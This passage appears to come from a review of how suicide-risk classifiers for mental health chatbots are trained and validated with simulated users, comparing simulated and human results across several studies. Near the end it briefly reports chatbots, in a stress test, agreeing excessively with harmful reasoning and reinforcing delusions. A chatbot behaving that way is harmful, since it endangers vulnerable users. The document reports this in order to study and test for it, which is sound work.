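During training, a classifier can learn to use any feature that separates the labels, so it may come to rely on one that has nothing to do with suicide. This is called shortcut learning.

Combining sources is the most obvious way to create a shortcut. Suppose a developer has plenty of safe messages from real users but hardly any risky ones, and fills the gap with simulated patients. The classifier can then get a perfect score by recognizing machine-written text, and it will do the same on a test built the same way. In use, where people write all the messages, it will flag almost nothing.

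MindGuard uses the same model to write both safe and risky messages, which removes that shortcut but can leave subtler ones. In the lonely patient's scenario, the early messages are safe and the late ones are risky. If most scenarios escalated like this, a classifier could do fairly well by counting messages, but it would then miss a person who opens with a plan to die. MindGuard also includes scenarios in which the patient's risk recedes or stays ambiguous, which should make counting less useful. Message length could be another shortcut if simulated patients write more when they are in crisis.

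Testing on more simulated conversations won't expose a classifier's reliance on the simulator's habits, because the test data contains the same habits. MindGuard's high score on the psychologists' messages makes it unlikely that the classifier depends mainly on GLM-4.6's style. The score is weaker evidence that the classifier doesn't depend on the order of events, since a psychologist playing a high-risk patient might also build up to the crisis.

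Before any human testing, a developer can check for shortcuts with little effort by training a very simple model on features that should not matter, such as the length of each message and its position in the conversation. If that model predicts the labels well, the full classifier could be using the same features. Poor predictions are less informative because they rule out only the features the developer tested.

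### When one model writes, labels and judges

If one model writes the risky messages, labels them and later evaluates the finished system, the same error can affect every stage. Suppose the model treats jokes about suicide as never serious. It writes them for simulated patients who are not at risk and labels them safe, so the classifier learns to ignore them. In the evaluation, the model then marks the classifier correct for not flagging them.

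This is worse than ordinary labeling errors because the classifier's errors overlap with the judge's, which inflates its measured sensitivity. Suppose the judge fails to recognize 20% of risky messages, and the classifier has learned to miss all of those and also misses 10% of the rest. Its true sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, but measured against the judge's labels it is 0.9. If the classifier instead misses 10% of risky messages for reasons unrelated to the judge's mistakes, its true sensitivity is 0.9, and the judge's labels still give about 0.9.

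MindGuard's main test avoids this overlap because psychologists wrote and labeled the messages. The overlap remains in the test of the whole chatbot, where the judge was GLM-4.6, which had also labeled MindGuard's training data. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist, the smaller MindGuard model cut missed crises by 70%, compared with 44% for the largest gpt-oss-safeguard. Some of that difference could come from MindGuard having learned to label crises as GLM-4.6 does, but probably not all of it, because MindGuard also did better when scored against the psychologists' labels.

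Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that a medical test may look better than it is unless researchers interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently. This seems to inflate results less than choosing clear cases does. Lijmer and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was about 1.3 times as high (margin of error 1.0 to 1.9) when the person establishing the diagnosis knew the test result. That figure may not apply to language models, where the same system can supply both the patient and the diagnosis.

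Byun and colleagues labeled about 4,000 training examples by majority vote among different models, which was significantly more accurate than labeling with a single model. Different models can still make the same mistake, particularly if they learned it from similar text.

Clinicians are the natural independent check, but their labels also need checking, because *DistressBench* reports a negative result on the reliability of clinicians' safety labels for individual turns. A developer who replaces the model judge with a single clinician may avoid the shared error but introduce unpredictable errors instead.

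## Results with simulated users set against results with people

Three studies gave simulated users and people the same tasks and compared how well an AI assistant did with each group. None is about suicide risk, but they show how much results can change when people replace simulated users.

### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK had to decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Most could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mainly internet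 searches or their own knowledge.

The researchers then had a language model play the participants. It received the same scenarios, chatted with the same assistants and answered the same questions, ten times for each combination of scenario and assistant.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
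| Simulated users with an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with an assistant | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People did worse with the assistants than without them. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and a little under half of its members named one. The simulated users scored higher than the control group, so a developer who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the assistants were better than an internet search.

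Bean and colleagues tested whether the scenarios that simulated users found easier were also easier for people. For each assistant, they fitted a line relating the two sets of scores, where a slope of 1 would mean that ten extra points for simulated users went with ten extra points for people. For naming conditions, the slopes were -0.01, -0.17 and -0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict how people would do, and a developer could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. There were only ten scenarios, though, and the margin of error for Command R+ includes a slope of 0.5.

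For choosing a course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, simulated users were right either every time or never, while people's scores varied less between scenarios. If simulated scores run from 0 to 100% and human scores from 30 to 60%, the slope is only 0.3 even when both groups find the same scenarios difficult. The simulation might therefore have been somewhat useful for ranking the scenarios, but it predicted poorly how many people would get each one right.

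The assistants named a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when they could read the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out something important. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose to check the assistant's suggestions against it.

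The second loss came when people chose among the suggestions. An assistant typically suggested about two conditions. A third of these suggestions were right, and people's final answers were only slightly more accurate than that. The model playing the user probably had an advantage here because it knows a good deal of medicine and can recognize the right diagnosis in a list even when told to play a layperson.

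The first loss is more relevant to a safety classifier, because its output also depends on what the user chooses to type. If simulated users state every important fact in their opening message, testing with them won't show how well the classifier works when real people leave some of those facts out.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act out scripted cases, so the comparison is between a language model and people playing patients. It is hard to guess how real patients would have done. Someone with an actual headache does not have to remember its details from a script, but may be too frightened or in too much pain to describe it well.

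All three assistants date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether people would benefit. A better assistant might ask for missing symptoms, which would help people more than simulated users who had already mentioned them. But the gap between results with simulated users and results with people could widen if the newer model also played the user.

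### Customer service

Some evidence on newer models comes from customer service. The other two studies used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. Software then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. It completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, completing up to 77.8%. It did worse than with people when the customers were models specially trained to imitate users, but the researchers attributed this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. A lower success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a simulated user is more realistic.

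The study also provides evidence that a simulator can sound more human without better predicting how an agent will perform with people. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people. With GPT-4o as the simulated customer, the gap was 9.6 percentage points, little more than the 8.1-point gap between different groups of people. Yet GPT-4o imitated customers poorly and hardly ever sent the short messages that people often sent. GPT-5.1 was closer to people in style and in how it reacted when things went wrong, but its gap was 17.2 points.

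Even the success rate is disputable. The people who played the customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures to be successful. They also judged a third of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Customers can't see the database, so they are sometimes wrong too, but their ratings and the software's measure different things.

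*Lost in Simulation* shows that the choice of simulator can change an agent's measured success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The agent was the same in both cases, but a developer who saw a rise of nearly nine points would normally assume it had improved. The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had already seen the tasks in training.

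They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. The agent's success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks close.

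The averages are close mainly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of the first difference would have appeared even with simulated customers, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may well succeed on the sixth attempt, but that doesn't explain the second difference. Across all levels of success with simulated customers, the average gap was 15.1 points.

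The gap was larger for some groups than for others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

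The success rates differed significantly between the two American dialects but not between countries. Among participants over 55, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, although the second group had only 22 people. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups.

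The researchers removed identity details from the instructions and compared every group with the same generic simulated customer. One simulated customer cannot match all the groups when their results differ by 19 points. A developer who tests a suicide classifier with one kind of simulated user could have the same problem, and the overall score would not show which people the classifier works badly for.

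*Lost in Simulation* also compared the causes of failure in 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, most failures came from the user misunderstanding something, being ambiguous or doing only part of what the task required. The researchers assigned the blame themselves, so the exact shares depend on their judgment. If the pattern is right, a developer working from simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it deal with confused customers.

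### Twenty thousand real conversations

All the people in these comparisons were acting. Stamatis and colleagues instead audited Ash using real conversations, 10,000 from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. Ash's safety classifier had also been trained on real usage, so the audit shows how much a classifier can miss even without simulated training data.

The classifier uses a fast model to pick out messages that might indicate risk and a slower language model to check them. If the second model also flags a message, the app displays a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also offer such resources in its replies, even if the classifier has flagged nothing.

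To look for cases the classifier had missed, the researchers ran an LLM judge over every conversation and sent clinicians the ones only the judge had flagged.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

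The classifier missed 80 confirmed conversations, and the chatbot, Ash, gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote "SH" near the end, and it was unclear what they meant. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves but gave no crisis resources in that conversation, though the user had received them a week earlier and did again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues counted all three as failures.

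The reported failure rate was 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. This rate makes the system look slightly better than it was, because clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of the 800. Of the 80 conversations in which the classifier failed and only the chatbot could provide crisis resources, about 4% ended without them.

The audit doesn't directly measure the classifier's sensitivity, because the clinicians did not check the 456 conversations that both the classifier and the judge had flagged. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed 80 out of 536, or about one in seven. The random sample of 600 suggests a higher miss rate. Clinicians found six cases in it, or 1%, which would mean about 200 in the full 20,000. If the classifier missed 80 of those 200, it missed 40%. Because this estimate rests on only six cases, the total could also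 be more than 400, in which case the classifier missed about a fifth.

The random sample was the only part of the audit that could reveal a conversation both the judge and the classifier had missed. The researchers found none among the 600 sampled, but they note that a sample of that size could easily miss a rare kind of failure.

The chatbot could interpret the private code of shapes and colors because the user had explained it earlier. The classifier runs separately and responds to references to suicide or self-harm in the user's text, but the coded messages contained no explicit references to either.

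Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash and several general-purpose models on four published sets of invented prompts. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the sets, so those sets couldn't distinguish between the models. Because the researchers ran the prompts on the chatbot without the classifier, comparing these scores with the 80 missed conversations can't show whether invented prompts would have predicted the classifier's mistakes.

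All 20,000 conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The researchers acknowledge that these users may differ from others in distress, trust and engagement. People who distrust the company are probably less likely to share their data, and they may also be less likely to tell its chatbot that they are suicidal. If so, users who only hint that they are suicidal would be more common among all Ash users than in the audit.

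Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which makes Ash and has funded a fifth author's research. Because the transcripts are private, outsiders can't check the labels. But the finding that the classifier missed 80 conversations is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

### From simulated conversations to human writing

None of the studies discussed here trained a classifier on simulated users and then measured how many real people at risk it detected in their chatbot conversations. Sword Health's work comes closest. Its original test of MindGuard used psychologists playing patients, but its test of a newer system, described in July 2026, also used text written by people who were not acting.

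*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes this system. Its classifier follows MindGuard's training method with a revised and larger set of examples. GPT-5-chat then rechecks every message the classifier flags and dismisses false alarms, such as metaphors or accounts of the past with no sign of current risk.

| Test material | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
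| Simulated conversations, judged as a whole | 92% | 15% |
| The same conversations, judged message by message | 57% | 4% |
| Reddit posts about mental health, from CRADLE Bench | 88% | 6% |
| Single prompts written by people, from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 | 88% | 2% |

The system appears to score only four points lower on human writing than on simulated conversations, and the margins of error overlap. The classifier caught 89% of the risky texts in both human-written sets without GPT-5-chat, whose recheck mainly removed false alarms. Assuming the revised training data is still mostly simulated, this is the best available evidence that a classifier can learn from simulated patients and still recognize risk in what people write.

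The 92% and the 88% measure different things. The system gets credit for a simulated conversation if it flags any message in it, and a typical conversation has 13 turns, whereas it has only one chance to flag a Reddit post. The 57% sensitivity for individual messages is not a fair comparison either, because several messages in a conversation can be risky and a single flag may be enough to get the user help.

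Psychologists found risk in 264 of the simulated conversations. The system first flagged risk at the same message as the first psychologist in 146 of them, earlier in 5, one message later in 37, and at least two messages later in 55. It never flagged the other 21. If every patient had left after the first message a psychologist flagged, the system would have caught the risk in 151 of the 264 conversations (57%).

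The simulated patients did not leave early because their instructions were to share what was relevant to their story and end the conversation when the scenario was complete. The system therefore nearly always had another chance to raise an alarm. Real users often stop without warning, and some would do so before a late alarm. The calculation uses a slightly strict standard, since it compares the system with the most alert psychologist, and the psychologists often disagreed about exactly when the risk began.

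The labels also differ between the tests. A simulated conversation counted as risky if at least one psychologist saw risk in it. When the researchers required a majority, the results for self-harm hardly changed, but the positive predictive value for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%. The tests on human writing left out harm to others, which probably made them easier.

The two results are also not independent, because the developers based their simulated patients on stories from CRADLE Bench, including its test set, and then used that test set for the Reddit posts. A system that handles a story well in a post has some advantage when a simulated patient tells a version of the same story. A better check would use posts that were not used to create the patients.

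Even then, a Reddit post differs from a chat because someone asking strangers for advice usually has to explain the whole situation at once. Someone talking to a chatbot can reveal it gradually, or write "it's happening again" and expect to be understood. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated patients may not capture the ambiguity and inconsistency of people in crisis, and call for validation on real conversations.

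A test written by people can still be easy. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes ASTRA, a monitor that uses GPT-5-chat to look for risk in whole conversations. To test it, three clinicians wrote both the user's and the chatbot's side of 100 conversations. ASTRA found all 21 in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. The clinicians had instructions to make half of the risky behavior subtle, such as a user who thinks about not waking up, but even these hints were ones that clinicians would recognize. With only 21 cases, the true sensitivity could also be as low as 84%.

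### From human writing to machine text

A classifier trained on human writing can also fail on text written by language models. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a self-harm detector trained on human writing from sources such as social media. The detector did reasonably well on tests made of similar material. In use, it had to process model-written text on all kinds of subjects, and it blocked so much harmless text that it was almost unusable.

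Zhang and Ren suggest two causes. One is that machines write differently from people. The other is that the detector was trained on a narrow range of subjects and then used on text about any subject. They also worked on IBM's safety software, and *OneShield* (2025), by DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, lists posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum, among the training data for the software's self-harm detectors. A detector trained mostly on posts like these may have trouble with a recipe or a legal question, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

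The result is therefore only indirect evidence about classifiers trained on simulated patients, but it does show that a detector can score well on familiar material and still fail badly enough to be useless. Zhang and Ren's detector raised false alarms, which users notice as soon as the chatbot refuses a harmless request. A classifier that has learned to expect long, explicit messages from simulated patients may instead fail to flag a short, vague message from a real person. This would produce no error message, so the developer might not find out without an audit like the one at Ash.

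## Ways to make simulated users more representative

Developers can change the model that plays the user, the information it receives, or the data they combine with its output. *The Average Patient* showed one remedy, which was to give each simulated patient a real person's symptom profile. Researchers have tested only a few remedies against people who were not acting.

### Training on real users' messages

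Naous and colleagues trained a small model to write the user's side of 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations, whereas chatbots normally learn to write the assistant's side. GPT-4o first summarized what the user wanted in each conversation. The researchers kept these summaries vague because a model given every detail tends to repeat them all.

On a measure of how much opening messages differ in vocabulary, the trained model scored 95, real users 94, and GPT-4o playing a user 74. The choice of simulated user also affected how well an assistant seemed to perform. As an assistant on programming and math problems, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when the trained model did.

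Naous and colleagues regard the assistant's lower score with the trained user model as more realistic, because chatbots prompted to act as users are too cooperative. They may be right, but no people attempted the same problems, so it's unclear which score is closer to what real users would get. The trained model also added requirements not in the original problem far more often than GPT-4o (44% against 1%), which would lower any assistant's score.

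This method doesn't use actors, so it could narrow both gaps. But a model trained on general ChatGPT conversations learns mostly from people who are not in crisis.

Slingshot has more relevant data from its mental health chatbot, Ash. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator on up to 160,000 Ash sessions. The simulator receives a real user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions, and a summary of the session it has to imitate. Prompted models playing the same users agreed with the chatbot too often and were almost never aggressive. The trained simulator came much closer to real users on both.

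More data did not always help. As the training data grew from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions, the simulator learned common patterns at the expense of rare ones, and its vocabulary became less varied. To correct this, the researchers trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell real sessions from simulated ones. They found the two messages in each simulated session that most clearly revealed it as simulated, generated eight alternatives for each, and trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing. They did this three times, training a new discriminator each time.

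Four members of the team then tried to pick the real session from each of a series of pairs. They were right 67% of the time for the version before this extra training and 55% for the version after it, where guessing would give 50%. Each version was tested on only 100 pairs, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The discriminator was more accurate, especially in long conversations. With the second-round simulator, its accuracy was 54% after one user message, 76% after ten and 90% after 25. A rater who reads only the opening of a conversation could therefore miss most of its flaws.

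The simulator is meant to expose a chatbot's faults, but Zhu and colleagues did not reward it for causing them. They expected realistic simulated users to run into faults about as often as real users do. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between the fault rate with simulated users and the fault rate with real users rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds. With so few chatbots, the true value of the later correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. GPT-5 identified the faults, and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of those it flagged in a sample of real sessions.

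The team also used simulated conversations to train three chatbots to make fewer faults. The training failed, even though the simulator had learned from real users. With real users, one chatbot's fault rate rose from 2.71% to 3.56% of its messages, and the other two showed no clear change. The simulator had predicted increases for all three, so testing on it would have given the company a useful warning.

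This remedy has the best evidence of narrowing both gaps, but it is weakest on rare behavior. If 1% of Ash sessions involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, 160,000 sessions would include about 1,600 such sessions, and the overall results could look good even if the simulator imitated those badly.

An easier method is to imitate only the style of real messages. To train a safety classifier, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) had a model write examples, each matching the length, tone and vocabulary of an existing request from real use or a published test. It did this for both safe and unsafe examples so that machine-like phrasing would not reveal the label. This should reduce differences in wording, but the model still determines what the user discloses and when.

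### A network of symptoms

In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) try to model why patients behave as they do. Their system represents each patient as a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviors and physical sensations that affect one another. For example, anxiety may stop a patient from talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes the anxiety worse. The system hides some of these connections at first, but the conversation can bring them out.

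GPT-5 expanded 516 published psychotherapy cases into 3,096 patient profiles. One model builds a network from a profile, and another plays the patient. The first model then tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation alone, and training favors conversations that make the network easier to reconstruct.

Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew well. Each then spent 15 minutes interviewing each of four simulators playing that patient, without knowing which was which. SimAI had the highest average on four of six scales, including 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity. It scored lower than the best competitor on staying in role (3.87 against 4.47) and on challenging the interviewer (3.63 against 3.90).

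SimAI's patients also varied more than those of three older simulators, but the network explains only part of this. On one measure of variety, SimAI scored 0.39, and the same underlying model scored 0.33 when given only the profile. The comparison included no real patients, so it can't show how much variety would be realistic.

A network of interacting symptoms could narrow the second gap, because it is meant to reproduce the causes of a patient's behavior. So far, however, the evidence shows only that clinicians find the simulated patients convincing. The networks also come from cases that therapists chose to write up, and clinicians decided which connections a patient might hide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the networks match the causes of real patients' behavior.

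### Mixing real and simulated data

A developer with a small amount of real data can add it to the simulated data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human-written training examples with synthetic ones in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets, keeping the total number of examples fixed. Performance fell only slightly until about 90% of the data was synthetic, then dropped steeply. Replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved performance. On one dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding about 17,000 synthetic ones.

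Other experiments point to different proportions of synthetic data. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that language models stayed within 3% of their original performance with up to 20% synthetic data. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026), a model recognized air traffic controllers' speech better when trained with 30% synthetic data than with 50% or 70%, although with the larger shares it had also seen fewer real recordings at any given point in training. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), synthetic examples improved a classifier as much as human-labeled ones up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, only more human-labeled examples improved it much.

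There is clearly no single best proportion to copy. The more consistent finding is that real examples contribute something that extra synthetic ones don't.

Two experiments in detecting suicidal posts support mixing real and synthetic data. A review, *Large Language Model for Mental Health* (2024), describes one in which classifiers trained on synthetic posts scored 0.82 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Adding 30% of a real Reddit dataset raised this to 0.88, slightly above the 0.75 to 0.87 that classifiers trained on real posts scored. In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts* (2025), Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman used synthetic posts to cover subjects that were rare in the real ones, such as racism. The combined data raised F1 on real posts from 0.87 to 0.91.

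In *SynSym*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show what synthetic data can leave out. They trained classifiers to recognize symptoms of depression in three sets of real posts.

| F1 on real posts | Real data only | Synthetic only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, direct Reddit posts | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Long Reddit posts | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Tweets, often figurative | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

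The researchers left figurative language out of the synthetic data because it makes labels ambiguous. Before testing the synthetic-only classifier on the tweets, they had a language model rewrite the tweets in clearer, more clinical language. The classifier still scored only 0.52, and real users' messages would not normally be rewritten first. Two psychiatrists gave a sample of the synthetic sentences almost perfect ratings, presumably because the sentences they saw had no faults.

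These experiments used posts, not conversations. Mixing in real examples narrows the second gap only if they come from people who are unwell. The real examples should also include both safe and risky cases, or the classifier may learn to detect whether an example is real or simulated instead of whether it is risky.

Researchers should keep real and synthetic test data separate. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier for young people's chats on 797 real excerpts and 2,124 synthetic ones combined, so the classifier's F1 of 0.88 reflects its performance on synthetic conversations more than on real ones.

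### What consent allows

Yu and colleagues also show how much work it takes to collect real conversations responsibly. They got consent from parents and agreement from the teenagers, then met each participant on a video call to help export the chats. Participants chose what to share, and the researchers collected 344 conversations from 15 people aged 13 to 21.

Participants should have this control, but they may leave out the conversations that a developer of a suicide classifier most needs. Synthetic data could not fill every gap, because the language models refused to write some of the most severe cases, such as a chatbot taking part in simulated child abuse.

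Slingshot instead asks Ash users during sign-up whether it may use their data for research. This produces far more conversations, but users don't know at sign-up what they will later reveal. The company automatically removes names, phone numbers and other identifiers, but this may not protect someone whose story is distinctive, and a simulator trained on that story might repeat parts of it.

Companies could publish statistics on user behavior without releasing any conversations. For example, they could report how many at-risk users decline a crisis number or stop replying soon after disclosing suicidal thoughts. Other developers could then check whether their simulated users do these things at similar rates. Companies would need to keep very small counts private.

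### Checks borrowed from standardized patients

Medical educators have ways of checking actors' performances that developers could adapt.

| Check | How it would work with a language model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Written fidelity checklist | Reviewers mark whether each fact, symptom and disclosure appeared as the persona specified | Done in part for VERA-MH |
| Monitoring for drift | The developer reruns the same personas after every model update and compares early messages with late ones | Proposal |
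| Review by people with lived experience | People who have been suicidal read the personas and a whole set of conversations, and say what is missing | Proposal |
| Blind detection test | Raters judge real and simulated conversations without knowing which are which | Done on a small scale by Zhu and colleagues |

The checklist should include what the patient must not reveal. In the Alberta examination, actors often volunteered information that candidates were supposed to ask for, and simulated patients do the same. A checklist can't show whether the persona itself is realistic, so it narrows only the first gap.

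The company that provides a simulator's language model may change it, and *Lost in Simulation* found that using a different simulator can shift test results. Rerunning old personas would reveal such a change, but it wouldn't show whether the simulator was accurate to begin with.

People with lived experience could help with the second gap as reviewers, because they may remember what they typed while hiding suicidal thoughts. They would need support and the freedom to stop. Those who volunteer may also be more open than people who never told anyone.

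A blind test can reveal either gap, but only in features that the raters notice. As with actors, the developer should also report how often raters mistake real users for simulated ones.

*A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients (USPs)* calls for uniform reporting of detection, training and assessment. A similar standard for simulated users could cover the model version, the full instructions and the number of conversations the developer discarded.

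### A validation plan with numbers

Suppose a developer has a classifier that catches 95% of at-risk simulated users and wants to know how well it will work on a chatbot where 1% of conversations involve risk. The numbers in this plan are invented unless a source is named.

The developer starts by comparing 200 real conversations that clinicians have confirmed as risky with 200 simulated ones.

| Behavior | Real | Simulated |
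|---|---|---|
| Mentions suicidal thoughts in the first message | 15% | 45% |
| Declines a crisis number | 40% | 10% |
| Stops replying within three messages of disclosing | 25% | 0% |

With 200 conversations in each group, differences of more than about ten points are unlikely to be due to chance, so the simulator needs work on all three behaviors. The comparison will miss any behavior that isn't on the list. Finding 200 real cases at random would also mean reading about 20,000 conversations, so most developers would start with those an existing classifier had flagged. Users who hint at risk would then be underrepresented, and the true differences might be larger.

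After improving the simulator, the developer trains a discriminator to tell real conversations from simulated ones and tests it on 400 new conversations, half of them real. If the discriminator is right 85% of the time, the developer can read the conversations it classified most confidently and look for what distinguishes the simulated ones from the real ones. An accuracy of 52% would be indistinguishable from guessing.

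A discriminator can score close to 50% even when the simulated users leave out an important group of real users. If 2% of real users write in a private code, no simulated users do, and the two groups are otherwise identical, the best possible discriminator would call every coded conversation real and every other conversation simulated. Out of 100 real and 100 simulated conversations, it would get 102 right, or 51%. Users at risk are so rare that the developer should also run this test separately on their conversations.

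Finally, clinicians label a random sample of real use without seeing the classifier's output. Of 100,000 conversations, the classifier has flagged 2,000. The clinicians read 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and find risk in 400, which suggests about 800 correct flags in total. They also read 5,000 of the 98,000 unflagged conversations and find risk in ten, which suggests about 196 missed cases. The estimated sensitivity is

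800 / (800 + 196) ≈ 80%

The simulated test had put sensitivity at 95%. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 69% to 89%, because the estimate of missed cases depends on only ten conversations. At five minutes per conversation, the reading would take 500 hours. That is a lot of time, but reading only the flagged conversations would give no estimate of how many cases the classifier missed.

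Small labeling errors can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. If clinicians wrongly saw risk in one of every 1,000 safe conversations, about five of the ten apparent misses would be labeling mistakes, and correcting them would raise the estimate to 89%. A second clinician should therefore check every apparent miss and a sample of the conversations labeled safe.

Even a perfect reading of the text can't identify users who never hint at their suicidal thoughts. The sample also excludes people who declined to share their data, and it may go out of date.

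*Backprompting* (2025) gives an example of this last step for a filter that detects health advice. The developers tested the filter on 5,000 samples from real use. Its error rate was 2.46% when trained on synthetic data and 3.88% when trained on existing academic datasets. For the filter trained on synthetic data, the accuracy and false positive rate add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the sample contained little or no health advice and that the test measured only false alarms. The samples also came from a single period, which the developers acknowledge may not be representative.

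### When unrepresentative tests are useful

Some developers deliberately make their tests unrepresentative, with good reason. If 1% of conversations involve risk, a representative test of 1,000 conversations contains about ten risky ones, and perhaps none of the most difficult kind. A stress test can consist entirely of difficult cases.

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots handle self-harm and medical advice. They divided each topic into increasingly specific subtopics, searched for published accounts of real harms, and used these to generate questions for four chatbots. The chatbots failed up to five times as often on these questions as on questions written by people. Existing safety classifiers also had serious weaknesses. A language model graded the answers, and human reviewers found errors in about 9% of a sample of 700.

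SimAI ran long conversations between 42 simulated users and three chatbots to test whether the chatbots would reinforce delusions. GPT-4o had the highest risk and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. These are older models, but the test found specific failures, including excessive agreement with harmful reasoning.

Some failures, such as a classifier ignoring a plausible message about an overdose, are worth fixing even if nobody knows how common they are. Stress tests are therefore well suited to deciding what to fix, checking whether a new version has brought back an old fault, and deciding whether a serious failure should delay a release. Naous and colleagues similarly recommend using simulation to find flaws that affect many users, and working with experts or particular groups of users to understand the finer details of user behavior.

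A developer needs representative data to estimate how many real users a classifier will miss, choose its threshold, or decide how many clinicians to hire to review its flags. Making a classifier more sensitive will improve its score on a stress test made up entirely of risky messages, but may worsen its results on a representative test, where it may flag thousands of harmless conversations.
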